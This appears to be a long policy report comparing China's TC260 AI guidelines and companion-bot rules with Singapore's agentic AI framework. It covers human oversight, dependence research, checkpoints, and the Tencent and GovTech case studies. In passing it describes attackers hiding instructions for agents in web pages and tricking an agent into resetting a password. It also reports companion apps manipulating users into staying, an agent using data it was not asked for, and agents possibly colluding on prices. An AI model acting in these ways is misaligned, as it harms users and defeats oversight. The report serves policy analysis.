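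The best evidence for dividing work well between people and AI comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden. In a trial of more than 100,000 women, half had their mammograms read by the usual two radiologists. For the other half, an AI system scored each mammogram's risk, and two radiologists read the riskiest while one read the rest. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and required 44% fewer readings. False alarms were about equally common in both groups. A radiologist still looked at every image, so a hospital could probably do the same under TC260's healthcare draft.

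People can also lose the skill that makes them useful reviewers. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. When working without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28% of procedures before its introduction and 22% afterwards. The study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, was observational, so something else that changed in those months may explain the drop. If the effect is real, it threatens both the emergency plan and the patient's right to refuse AI, since each depends on doctors who can still work without it. Hospitals could have doctors do some procedures unaided each week, though the doctors would then miss growths that the system would have found.

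The bank's assumption that reviewers correct 70% of the errors they see now looks optimistic. At 40%, they would correct 48 of the 120 flagged errors, and 152 errors would remain each day. The bank can measure the true rate by mixing files with known errors into the queue and counting how many the officers catch, as long as it removes those files before anyone receives a letter. Officers may resent the test if their pay depends on it. It works better if the bank uses it to judge the review process and responds to a low score by giving each officer fewer files or better information.

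### Whether the reviewer becomes the one to blame

Even at 70%, the bank would issue 36 wrong decisions a day with an officer's approval, about five for each reviewer. If one of these ruins a family, the bank can blame the officer who signed it, even though the bank chose the application, the six minutes and the number of staff.

Elish (2019) named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can end up absorbing the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of the cases was the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and suddenly left the pilots to fly a plane whose speed readings had failed.

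*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight expected of them. On this view, requiring human review can be worse than not requiring it, because the requirement makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt. TC260's healthcare draft is open to the same criticism, since it leaves ethical responsibility with physicians, who seldom choose which system their hospital buys.

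Even weak review helps people. Without the seven reviewers, another 84 applicants a day would live with a wrong decision, so it would be odd to remove the reviewers to spare them blame. That is a reason to have reviewers, but it doesn't justify holding them responsible for the errors they miss.

A second reply is that, under Chinese law, compensation does not normally depend on who signed the file. Under Article 1191 of the Civil Code, an employer is liable for harm its staff cause in the course of their work, and it can recover the money only from employees who acted deliberately or with gross negligence. Under Article 1218, the hospital pays when its medical staff are at fault. An officer who missed an error in a six-minute check should therefore not be liable to the applicant. The two articles don't prevent the officer from losing a bonus or promotion, or a physician from facing professional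 discipline.

The January draft of TC260's general guide also places responsibility higher in the firm. It asks firms to name one person primarily responsible for an application's safety, and to record important decisions such as the choice of model, data sources and deployment method. With those records, an investigator can ask why the bank allowed six minutes a file as well as why an officer missed the error. The draft also recognises that fault is hard to assign when nobody can fully explain a system. Where an application could endanger people's safety, TC260 encourages firms to arrange unconditional relief in advance, so that victims of a serious accident get help at once without having to show who was responsible. This would reduce the pressure to find a culprit quickly, but it would not cover a wrongly refused loan.

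Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to show that the algorithm suits the task and that people can actually oversee it as planned. The bank could do the same by running the planted-error test before launch and setting a minimum score. If officers catch too few errors at six minutes a file, the bank would have to give them more time, automate less or openly accept that nobody is checking those decisions.

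## What the guidelines ask of users, and the rules on AI companions

TC260's advice to users is meant for people who use AI at work, such as a loan officer who reads the bank's refusals, and for people who use it privately, such as a teenager who talks to a chatbot. The official interpretation lists four points, which SESEC translates as using apps rationally, obeying the law, protecting themselves and fulfilling their obligations.

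According to Jiang and Shi, the guidelines say people should use AI in moderation, understand AI emotional services properly and treat AI as "a tool to assist real life". They should also avoid addiction and not let AI replace real company and activities. A man who rehearses a difficult phone call to his sister with a chatbot is following this advice if he then rings her, but not if he tells the chatbot everything and never rings. The published accounts give no number of hours for moderate use.

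The April draft also asked users to keep their independent judgment and not to use AI for deception, forgery or harassment, according to Digital Policy Alert. The final text keeps the point about independent judgment in the line about blind reliance that Mok highlights. Published accounts of the final text don't mention the three misuses, but its advice to obey the law covers the worst of them. For example, cloning a colleague's voice to get money from the colleague's parents is already fraud. The draft's wording would add something only where the deception is legal, such as passing off AI-written condolences as one's own.

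TC260 has drafted a separate security guide for people who use AI services. The committee took comments on the draft from 13 to 27 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened consultation on Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guide* (2026).

### Cocoons, misleading and degradation

The guidelines also warn information and communication services against "information cocoons, cognitive misleading and cognitive degradation". Recommendation systems create the cocoons. Jiang and Shi quote the other two terms without defining them. Cognitive misleading presumably means giving people false beliefs through AI-generated or recommended content, as when a chatbot tells a cook that a poisonous mushroom is edible. Cognitive degradation is presumably a decline in the ability to think, as when a student can no longer plan an essay after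 having every one drafted for her.

A service can correct a false belief with one message, but a lost ability may take months to rebuild. The remedies can also conflict. A chatbot that was always right would mislead nobody, but it might weaken its users' thinking more than one that made mistakes, because they would never have a reason to check its answers. Wang Meihua, a People's Daily journalist, made a similar argument in *如果AI代替我们来思考* (2026), comparing thinking to a muscle that needs exercise. The experiments described below are a better test of this claim than the analogy.

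### Which services the April rules cover

China has binding rules as well as advice for AI companions, which are chatbots that people use for friendship, romance or comfort. The Cyberspace Administration and four other agencies issued interim measures on human-like interactive AI services on 10 April 2026, a week before TC260 released its draft guidelines. The measures took effect on 15 July.

Article 2 applies the rules to services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating, and that offer the Chinese public sustained emotional interaction, according to the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation (2026). Customer service, question answering, work assistance, education and research are exempt only if they involve no such interaction. An AI homework tutor that discusses a pupil's loneliness every evening could therefore lose its exemption.

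The word "sustained" is hard to interpret. Just Security calls the phrase it appears in murky and notes that the rules leave much of the judgment to providers. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (2026), the Chinese legal scholars Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin also criticise the definitions and suggest combining a general definition with a list of examples.

### What a provider must do when a user is in danger

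Providers must promptly identify risks to a user's safety while protecting the user's privacy. Under Article 13, if a user shows extreme emotion, the service must produce calming messages and encourage the user to seek help. If a user is clearly about to attempt suicide, is harming themselves or faces a serious financial loss, the provider must step in to help and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. To make this possible, Article 12 has providers ask users for their age and a guardian or emergency contact when they sign up.

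The December 2025 draft went further by requiring a member of staff to take over the conversation when a user explicitly spoke of carrying out suicide or self-harm. AI Safety in China believes that regulators dropped requirements that companies would have found hard to meet at scale.

Suppose a companion app has 100,000 users, 50 of whom are in real danger in a given month, and its detector catches 45 of them but also flags 1% of everyone else. The app would get about 1,045 alarms a month, or 35 a day, which a small team could handle. At the same rates, a service with 100 million users would get about 35,000 a day. Human takeover therefore suits small providers better than very large ones, although the large ones have more money to pay for it.

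False alarms also matter under the final rules. If the small app contacted a relative after every alarm, it would wrongly frighten about 1,000 families a month. If it waited for an unmistakable statement, it would miss people who only hint. And if a girl's distress comes from her father's violence, a message to him could make things worse.

### Children and virtual partners

Article 14 bans virtual partners, virtual relatives and other virtual intimate relationships for anyone under 18, even with a parent's consent. Children under 14 need consent from a parent or guardian to use any other human-like service that the rules cover.

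Providers also have to offer a minors' mode with time limits and regular reminders of reality. Guardians must be able to receive safety alerts, see a summary of the child's use, block particular characters and restrict spending. AI Safety in China describes this as several modes for different ages, but the translated article is looser and requires a minors' mode with controls suited to different age groups.

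These rules depend on identifying which users are minors. A commentary on the news site Huanqiu, *严禁向未成年人提供虚拟亲密关系服务* (2026), said that existing minors' modes were often a formality because apps did not require proof of identity and teenagers could easily get around them. The new rules require effective measures to identify minors and a way for people to complain about the result. Without a complaint process, an adult mistaken for a minor may suddenly lose access to an AI companion.

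### Limits on encouraging dependence

Article 8 forbids providers from pandering to users so much that they become emotionally dependent and their real relationships suffer. It also forbids psychological manipulation that leads users to make unreasonable decisions. Article 10 forbids providers from making it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' minds or cause addiction.

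Providers must tell users that they are dealing with AI, and repeat this prominently, for example in a pop-up, if a user appears overly dependent. After every two hours of continuous use, the service must remind the user of the time. It must let users leave at once when they ask to by voice, keyword or button, and may not keep talking to hold them back.

The final text is looser than the draft on some of these points and stricter on others.

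| Subject | December 2025 draft | Final rules | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit talk of suicide | A person takes over the conversation | Provider assists and alerts a contact | Looser |
| Two hours of continuous use | Reminder to pause | Reminder to watch the time | Looser |
| Training models on conversations | Separate consent for all interaction data | Separate consent only for sensitive personal data | Looser |
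| Imitating an older user's relatives | Banned | No ban; guidance and risk warnings | Looser |
| Users aged 14 to 17 | Guardian's consent for emotional companionship | No consent, but no virtual partners or relatives | Mixed |
| Leaving a conversation | Easy exit from emotional companionship services | Easy exit from all covered services | Stricter |
| Fines | None of their own | RMB 10,000 to 200,000 in serious cases | Stricter |

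Article 2 of the draft already covered only emotional interaction, so the changes to the scope were the word "sustained" and the list of exemptions. AI Safety in China reports instead that regulators narrowed the scope from all human-like AI.

The change on older users is probably the most debatable. Under the draft, no company could have sold a 78-year-old widow a chatbot that spoke like her late husband. The final rules let her decide, which respects her as an adult, and the chatbot may comfort her. She is also exposed if it starts recommending investments, though Article 8 would forbid manipulating her into buying them.

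The draft also required providers to assess users' emotions and dependence "so long as user privacy is protected", in the translation quoted by the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The final rules no longer state this duty explicitly, but providers must still be able to warn of excessive dependence, which would be hard to do without analysing intimate conversations.

### What the large companies did

Shortly before the rules took effect, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent announced that they were suspending the "AI agent" features of their chatbots, Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). Euronews' *New rules leave Chinese users mourning AI boyfriends and girlfriends* (2026) reports that the three firms pulled their companion apps. According to Just Security's more precise account, the firms removed custom characters, which exist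 purely for companionship, and left their general assistants unchanged.

The rules do not ban virtual partners for adults, so the companies went further than they had to. Removing the characters was presumably easier than checking ages, watching for distress and deciding what "sustained" means. As a result, adults lost characters they had grown attached to. The rules soften such a loss a little by requiring providers to announce the closure of a service, in advance if possible, and giving users the right to copy their chat histories.

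### Evidence on emotional dependence

In 2025, the China Youth and Children Research Center surveyed more than 8,500 minors. Xinhua reports that over 60% had used AI and more than a fifth said they wanted to talk only to AI. This is worrying, but the survey can't show whether these children withdrew because of AI or were already withdrawn when they turned to it.

Researchers can separate the two by randomly assigning what people use. Fang and colleagues (2025), a team from MIT and OpenAI, did this in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, asking 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Each participant got text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and talked about personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

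Participants assigned personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier than those assigned open-ended ones, but tended to be less dependent on the chatbot. Voice at first seemed to leave people less lonely and less dependent than text did, but this advantage shrank among heavy users.

People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier and more dependent on it, and they socialised less. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, so this is only a correlation, and people may have talked more because they were lonely. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether using one makes people lonelier than not using one.

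Kirk and colleagues (2025) provided stronger evidence about the effects of design in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They randomly assigned about 3,500 people to versions of an AI model that differed in how strongly they sought a relationship with the user. People enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less as the four weeks went on, but grew more attached to them and more inclined to seek AI company in future. A month of use brought no discernible benefit to psychological or social health.

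Because people were randomly assigned to versions, the design must have caused the extra attachment. Attachment was highest with a moderately relationship-seeking model, so a regulator who targeted only the most relationship-seeking companions would miss the ones that create the most attachment.

Companions can still help for a while. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found that chatting with one relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. The longest experiment lasted a week, and its result is compatible with the month-long one because a conversation can cheer someone up each evening without improving their life.

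The participants in these experiments were adults, while the April rules are strictest about minors. Wang Zhechen, a psychology researcher at Fudan University, told Xinhua that children and older people form attachments more readily because AI is always available, endlessly patient and compliant. This is plausible, but a randomized experiment that gave minors virtual partners would be hard to justify, so the ban on virtual partners for minors is best seen as a precaution.

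### Evidence on lost skill and effort

Experiments on learning give clearer results. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than classmates without one, but 17% worse in a later exam without AI. Students who used a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers did 127% better in practice, and the harm in the exam largely disappeared.

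Adults at work can have the same problem. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 software developers to complete a task with a programming library they didn't know. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz on the library afterwards, compared with 67% for those without, and did not finish the task significantly faster. The sample is small, and because the quiz came soon after the task, the experiment doesn't show how long the gap lasts.

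The evidence on effort is weaker. Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers for *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* and found that those who trusted AI more reported thinking less critically when they used it. But people are poor judges of their own thinking, and the workers may have trusted AI most on tasks that needed little thought.

The two experiments show people failing to gain a skill, whereas "degradation" suggests losing one they already had. The Polish colonoscopy study is closer to showing such a loss, but it was observational. Losing a skill matters most when people still need it to check the AI system or to work without it. Some losses do no harm, and few people mind that they can no longer do long division if a calculator is always at hand.

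The Turkish result also suggests that telling students to use AI less is a poor remedy. Both groups had AI, and a decision by the designers of one group's tutor protected that group.

### Whether advice to users shifts responsibility

One objection to advising users is that if a company designs a companion to keep people talking, advice about moderation gives the harder task to the person with less power. A lonely user is unlikely to resist such a design by remembering the advice in TC260-005. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps. In more than a third, the app replied with a manipulative message, for example by making the user feel guilty for leaving. In experiments, such messages increased people's activity after saying goodbye by up to 14 times.

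The objection is not decisive, because China has more than advice to users. The guidelines also ask providers to let people opt out and to prepare for emergencies, and the April rules put almost every duty on the provider. The ban on prolonging a conversation after someone asks to leave fits the farewell messages almost exactly. Chen Liang, a law dean in Chongqing, told Xinhua that the rules would encourage companies to move away from maximising engagement.

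Xin Yanyan, a researcher at Fudan University, sees this as a difference between China and the United States. Xin's *价值嵌入与程序防御* (2026), which discusses the December draft, argues that American law treats AI as a neutral tool, leaves users to decide how close to get to it and bear the consequences, and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide. Xin says Chinese regulators accept that users are vulnerable and try to build values into the design. The guidelines don't fully fit this contrast, because their phrase "a tool to assist real life" is close to the view that Xin calls American. IAPP also notes that U.S. state legislatures have passed similar laws on disclosure and user safety.

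The April rules have two weak points. They forbid a service from having addiction as a goal, but a company can say that its goal was enjoyment. Regulators can look at results instead, because providers must report how long people use the service in their safety assessments. Users can also miss the two-hour reminder by accident. Someone who talks to a companion in four 110-minute sessions a day spends more than seven hours with it and may never see the reminder.

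The fines are low too. An app with 100,000 customers who each pay RMB 20 a month earns RMB 2 million a month, so the maximum fine of RMB 200,000, which applies only if someone's life or health has been harmed, equals about three days' revenue. Regulators' power to shut down a service is a much greater threat, and it may explain why the large companies acted before the rules took effect.

Protection also depends heavily on age. Dong and Wang criticise the rules for sorting vulnerable people by this criterion alone and propose adding their mental condition. A cheerful 17-year-old gets more protection than a severely depressed 30-year-old man, who receives help only once the provider notices that he is distressed or becoming dependent.

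A user may not get even that if he confides in a general assistant whose provider has decided that it offers no sustained emotional interaction. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, some users became dependent on an assistant of this kind. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to guard against overreliance, but only among minors. For an adult attached to an ordinary chatbot, the only rule may be TC260's advice to use it in moderation, which he has to apply himself.

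## What Singapore published in the same week

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates telecommunications and media and promotes the country's digital economy, published two documents on 20 and 21 May 2026. One is a framework for governing AI agents, and the other is a playbook to help companies adopt AI. Both are for organisations, whereas TC260 addresses part of its advice to ordinary people who use AI.

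CoinGeek paired China's guidelines with the playbook and presented both as advice on preserving human leadership. The playbook is mostly a guide to courses, advisers and grants, and it has no advice on when a person should overrule an AI system, so the two are a poor match. CoinGeek also attributes to the playbook a sentence about equipping workers with new capabilities that does not appear in it. The framework for agents is a closer match to China's guidelines, since much of it concerns how people control what an AI system does.

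### The playbook for adopting AI

IMDA developed its *AI for Enterprise Impact Playbook* with Workforce Singapore and SkillsFuture Singapore, the state agencies for employment and training. The three agencies drew on more than 1,000 engagements with companies, according to IMDA's press release, *Building AI-Ready Enterprises* (2026). The playbook supports a national programme to help 10,000 companies with AI over three years and make 100,000 workers "AI bilingual", meaning able to apply AI in their own field.

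The playbook has three steps: diagnose, match and act. A company first rates itself from level 1 to level 4 on five dimensions of readiness: its leaders' plans for AI, the skills and attitudes of its staff, how it manages and governs its data, how far it has built AI into its systems, and the value it gets from AI. This should take 10 to 15 minutes. The company then matches its ratings to government support, picks two or three priorities for the next three months and repeats the diagnosis after six months. For example, a bakery chain with sales records scattered across four spreadsheets would be at level 1 for data. The playbook would advise it to check what data it has, move the important records to basic cloud storage and write a simple policy on how staff may use AI.

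Under the Singapore guidance, a company between two levels should choose the higher one because it is progressing. This is encouraging, but a company with half-finished data controls would then get advice meant for companies that have finished them.

IMDA treats technological and workforce changes as a single process. It encourages companies to redesign jobs around AI, retrain existing staff and eventually create roles that exist only because of AI. Grants can pay for some of this. IMDA gives no advice on redundancies in the playbook, although it tells the most advanced companies to "actively manage the workforce transition". The bank that no longer needs 170 of its loan officers could claim to be following that advice whether it retrained or dismissed them.

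### Whether Singapore and China coordinated

There is no sign that the two governments coordinated their documents, although they do discuss AI. At their first digital policy dialogue, in June 2024, they agreed to better understand each other's AI governance frameworks, according to *Singapore and China advance cooperation at inaugural Singapore China Digital Policy Dialogue* (2024), from Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI. The second dialogue, in September 2025, dealt mainly with data flows and digital trade. Singapore also presented its national AI strategy, but MDDI's *Singapore and China deepen exchange in digital economy* (2025) mentions no joint guidelines on AI.

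A China-Singapore event on AI took place in Singapore on 28 April 2026, three weeks before TC260 published its guidelines. The Academy of Contemporary China and World Studies' announcement, *AI for Global Civilization* (2026), lists scholars, cultural organisations and companies among the roughly 100 participants, but no regulators.

Conference schedules are a simpler explanation for the timing. TC260 released its guidelines at an annual conference in Nanning, while IMDA announced the playbook at Asia Tech x Singapore, an event it helps to organise. The framework for agents updated a text from January.

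Alibaba helped draft TC260's guidelines, and IMDA thanks Alibaba's cloud business, Tencent and Ant International for supporting its framework. All eight government agencies that IMDA thanks are Singaporean. Some similar ideas may therefore have reached both governments through the same companies.

### The four parts of the framework for agents

Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, launched the framework at Davos on 22 January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as the first of its kind. Version 1.5, published on 20 May, incorporates comments from more than 60 companies. The framework applies to organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them.

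IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. Action-space is what the agent's tools and permissions allow it to do. Autonomy is how much the agent decides for itself when working toward a goal. An agent that can change any file in a bank but has to ask before each change has a large action-space and little autonomy. The bank could make the agent safer by removing its access to most files, even if the agent could then work on the rest without asking.

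#### Limit the risks first

IMDA asks firms to estimate how likely an agent is to go wrong and how much harm would follow. The harm is greater if the agent handles sensitive data, can change records as well as read them, or takes actions that are hard to reverse. Mistakes are more likely if the task is complex or the agent plans its own steps. Access to the open web also adds risk because attackers can hide instructions for the agent in a web page. IMDA notes that software that follows fixed rules is a better choice than an agent for some tasks.

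Dayos, an automation company based in Singapore, applied a similar test to its own IT support. It scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it and whether a person could realistically check every step. Its agent now handles about 60% of requests, including password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer later audits a sample. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent proposes a repair and an engineer approves it. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

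The scores depend on judgments that can be wrong. Dayos counts password resets as fully reversible, but a thief who tricked the agent into resetting a director's password could copy the director's files before anyone noticed. Resetting the password again would not undo the theft.

After choosing a task, the firm should give the agent only the tools and data it needs. Each agent should have its own identity, tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent, so that investigators can tell who was responsible for it. Employees should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. Some risk will remain, and IMDA leaves each organisation to decide whether it is tolerable.

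#### Make humans meaningfully accountable

IMDA suggests dividing responsibility inside a firm so that senior managers decide what agents may be used for, product teams build and test them, security teams look for weaknesses, and users follow the rules and report faults. If the agent comes from a supplier, the contract should make clear who is responsible for security, performance and data protection. A firm that can't find out how a supplier's agent stores data should consider keeping sensitive data away from it.

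People can't watch everything an agent does, and IMDA concedes that continuous oversight becomes impractical at scale. It recommends checkpoints, where the agent has to stop until a person approves. A firm might set them for:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare
- irreversible actions, such as deleting data permanently, sending messages or making payments
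- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
- limits chosen by the user, such as a maximum price for purchases

Requests for approval should be short and make the risk clear. For a complicated plan, letting the person edit it may be more useful than offering only "yes" or "no". For a high-risk action, the firm can require written reasons. If the supervisor is unreachable, the system should refuse the action by default.

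#### Apply technical controls

An instruction such as "do not open the payroll file" is a weak control because an agent may misread it or an attacker may get the agent to ignore it. IMDA prefers controls that make the action impossible, at least where a fixed rule can describe the danger. It accepts that another AI model may be better at detecting harmful content, which takes too many forms for fixed rules.

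Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses strict controls for an agent that runs its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director chooses which employee records the agent may use and sets the maximum total it may transfer. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those limits. The agent never sees salaries or bank details, so an attacker who takes control of it can't make it reveal them. The controls would not help if the director set the wrong maximum.

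Before launch, firms should test an agent's whole sequence of actions as well as its final answer. Google and three Singaporean agencies, including IMDA, did this with an agent that helped people apply for social assistance. They gave it personal details that the application didn't need, and in a significant number of cases it included them anyway. In its recorded reasoning, the agent sometimes treated the details as relevant and sometimes acted as if it had to use all the information it had. Testing only the finished form would have revealed the mistake but not these two explanations. IMDA warns that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions, so these records can suggest why an agent made a mistake but can't prove it.

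After launch, IMDA recommends extending access gradually, monitoring the agent and keeping failure records that nobody can delete. A firm should also review changes in proportion to their risk. Rewording an instruction might need only a quick check, while replacing the underlying model might need a full review.

#### Enable users' responsibility

The framework treats customers who deal with an agent differently from employees who work with one. Customers mainly need information, so the firm should tell them at the start of a conversation that they are dealing with an agent, what it can do and how it uses their data. They should also have a human to contact if the agent malfunctions or they are unhappy with a decision.

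Employees also need training, including in the ways agents commonly fail. IMDA is concerned that agents will take over the simple tasks that new staff learn from. A firm might then have nobody who could do the work by hand if the agent stopped working. IMDA proposes identifying the core skills of each job and giving people enough practice to keep them.

### What version 1.5 added

The May version adds a section on systems with several agents. Some risks come from agents with different goals. For example, a customer service agent may offer refunds to settle complaints quickly, while another blocks them to protect revenue. Pricing agents at rival companies may monitor each other's prices and settle on higher ones, even if nobody told them to collude. A firm may also lose track of how many agents it has.

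Mistakes can also accumulate. If five agents work in sequence and each does its step correctly 98% of the time, about one result in ten will contain a mistake, assuming the mistakes are independent and nobody catches them. A firm that tested each agent separately might greatly overestimate the reliability of the whole system. IMDA therefore advises testing agents together as well as separately.

Version 1.5 added ways to check whether human review still works despite automation bias. A firm can track how often reviewers reject or change what an agent proposes, and how quickly they respond. IMDA suggests that a low rejection rate or a very short response time may mean reviewers are approving without thinking.

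The rejection rate means little unless the firm also knows how often the agent is wrong. If an agent makes mistakes in 10% of its actions, a reviewer who rejects 1% is missing at least nine mistakes in ten. If the agent is wrong only 1% of the time, the same reviewer could be catching every mistake. The firm could tell the two cases apart by planting known errors, as the bank could do with its loan files. IMDA does not suggest this for reviewers.

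Version 1.5 changed less on checkpoints. IMDA's list of the main changes includes no new rules on when to require approval. However, the law firm Baker McKenzie points out that the new version treats human approvals, access controls and logging as core components of an agent. This encourages engineers to design approvals from the start instead of adding them later. Version 1.5 also has 15 case studies, some of which show checkpoints in use.

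### Tencent's coding assistant

Tencent's engineers use an agent called CodeBuddy, which can plan, write, test and deploy software. It can also run commands on a computer and connect to outside services, so a bad command could do real damage.

To avoid tiring engineers with requests, Tencent asks for approval according to the risk of each action:

| What the agent wants to do | Default rule |
| --- | --- |
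| Read a file or list a folder | No approval |
| Change files | Approval, which lasts for one session |
| Run a command | Approval, which lasts permanently for that project or command |
| Request something from the internet | Approval |
| Use an outside tool | Rules that allow, ask or refuse, with an extra check on first connection |

Users and organisations can adjust these defaults. A team building an internal prototype might let the agent edit files freely, while a team with access to customer data would require more approvals.

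CodeBuddy also explains complicated commands in plain language. In Tencent's example, the command would copy a database. CodeBuddy explains that it will compress the copy, save it to a stated location and leave the original unchanged. An engineer can judge this much more easily than a line of code. But the explanation does not mention that the copy itself could be a risk if the database contains customers' personal details, and an engineer who relied on the explanation might not think of that.

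The permanent approval for commands is the most questionable choice, because a command can do more harm than a file edit. Tencent tries to compensate by monitoring commands for signs of tampering. If an engineer has approved a command that fetches documentation, and a later version also writes an unexpected file, CodeBuddy can prompt for approval again. This arrangement saves the engineer from approving the same harmless command every day, but it makes safety depend on software detecting the harmful version. Tencent gives no figures on how often the software detects such changes.

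### GovTech's phased rollout

The Government Technology Agency (GovTech) builds digital services for Singapore's government. In October 2025 it gave its developers two coding agents, Windsurf and GitHub Copilot's agent mode, and added Claude Code in April 2026. Before the rollout, it tested for common failures and attacks, such as attempts to manipulate an agent.

GovTech limited the first phase in three ways. Only its own employees could use the agents, because GovTech could train its employees more easily than developers across the whole government. They could use the agents only on systems that were not critical infrastructure and gave less access to data. They could not connect the agents to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections.

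During this phase, GovTech prepared controls for wider use. It began setting up central logs and tested a way for developers to reach approved MCP servers from an isolated environment. It also had people attack the system to test its safeguards. In the second phase, which was beginning when IMDA published the case study, GovTech planned to include developers in other agencies, then outside vendors and contractors. The first approved connection was to Figma, a design tool.

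Developers in the first phase had to approve so many commands that GovTech let them run agents in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer where some commands need no approval. A mistake inside a well-built sandbox can't spread, so developers can focus on actions that affect something outside it.

A phased rollout delays the benefits for later users. The evidence from the first phase may also be too favourable, because trained employees working on low-risk systems will probably have fewer accidents than contractors using agents with outside tools. GovTech can't assume that the second phase will go as well as the first, and it has not published the number of incidents in either.

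### How the framework compares with China's guidelines

| Question | China's guidelines | Singapore's framework |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What they cover | AI applications in general | Agents built on generative AI models |
| Who they address | Developers, service providers and users | Organisations that deploy agents |
| Legal force | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| When a person steps in | At "key stages" | At checkpoints, with examples |
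| Emotional dependence | Advice to users | Not covered |
| Employment | A clause in the draft, perhaps dropped | Loss of skills and of entry-level training |
| Environment | One of six harms | Not covered |

The bank's loan-screening application falls within China's guidelines. It would fall within Singapore's framework only if the bank turned it into an agent, for example by having a language model ask applicants for missing payslips and pay out the loans. Even without that change, most of IMDA's advice on access and testing would be useful to the bank.

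#### Legal force and whose interests come first

Neither document introduces fines. *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, by the law firm CMS, describes Singapore's framework as a best-practice guide. Companies still have a reason to follow both documents, because each comes from a regulator or a committee close to one. TC260's technical documents have also served as groundwork for national standards, whereas IMDA promises only to keep its framework up to date.

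The two documents start from different interests. SESEC believes that China's guidelines put national interest and social order first, although the nine principles do not say so. IMDA's framework starts from the interests of the organisation, which should manage its risks so that it can adopt agents with confidence. The framework warns about harm to others, such as unfair hiring and wrong medical appointments, but it lets the organisation decide how much risk is tolerable, even when customers bear most of it.

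TC260's guidelines, in SESEC's translation, include a right to opt out, whereas IMDA's framework calls only for a human contact for dissatisfied customers. A loan applicant who distrusts AI would therefore be better off under China's guidelines, provided the bank followed them.

#### When a human must approve

Neither the published accounts of China's guidelines nor the country's policy on agents lists the decisions that require human involvement, but IMDA describes four kinds of checkpoint that engineers can build.

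Even so, a firm can't apply IMDA's examples mechanically. IMDA lists sending a message as an irreversible action, and the bank sends 10,000 decisions a day. At one minute per letter, the bank would need about 21 people to approve them all, and they would have little time to notice a mistake. The bank would do better to let the agent send standard letters and require approval for unusual ones. The framework permits this, since its examples are suggestions.

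#### How concrete the advice is

Singapore's framework is much more practical than TC260's short interpretation, which tells service providers to set up emergency intervention but not how. An engineer can copy Tencent's table of permissions or GovTech's limits on the first phase. But the case studies are weak evidence that the methods work, because the organisations describe their own systems, some sell the products they describe, and none reports a deployment that failed.

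Comparing only these two texts also makes China's advice look vaguer than it is, because TC260 covers shutdown, takeover and agents more fully in its January draft and its September framework.

#### Dependence, jobs and the environment

China's guidelines cover several harms that IMDA leaves out, including emotional dependence. IMDA discusses overreliance only at work, where a reviewer may trust an agent too much or forget how to do a task. It notes that humanlike design can influence the people who oversee agents but doesn't consider whether users may grow attached to the agents.

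On employment, IMDA worries about what a firm will lose if its staff forget their skills. The framework doesn't mention workers who lose their jobs to AI agents, and the playbook addresses them only through retraining and job redesign.

IMDA's framework does not mention energy use either. This is a gap, because the framework suggests having agents monitor other agents, which takes extra computing power. China's guidelines at least list environmental damage as a harm.

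#### Which one a firm should use

China's guidelines are more useful to a company that sells AI companions, because emotional dependence is likely to be its greatest ethical risk. If the company operates in China, the binding rules on companions matter even more. A company that wants an agent to handle invoices or write software will get more from Singapore's framework. A small firm that has never used AI might start with the playbook, though the grants are only for companies in Singapore.

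The bank could use both. Before building a lending agent, it could go through TC260's six harms and ask whom the agent might hurt, including people who never become customers. It could then use IMDA's framework to decide what the agent may access, which payments need approval and how to introduce the agent. If it used only IMDA's framework, it might build a well-controlled agent that gave applicants no way to choose a human officer. Its engineers would know from China's guidelines that people must stay in control, but without IMDA's framework they would have to work out most of the controls themselves.

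## How to check whether an AI application follows the guidelines

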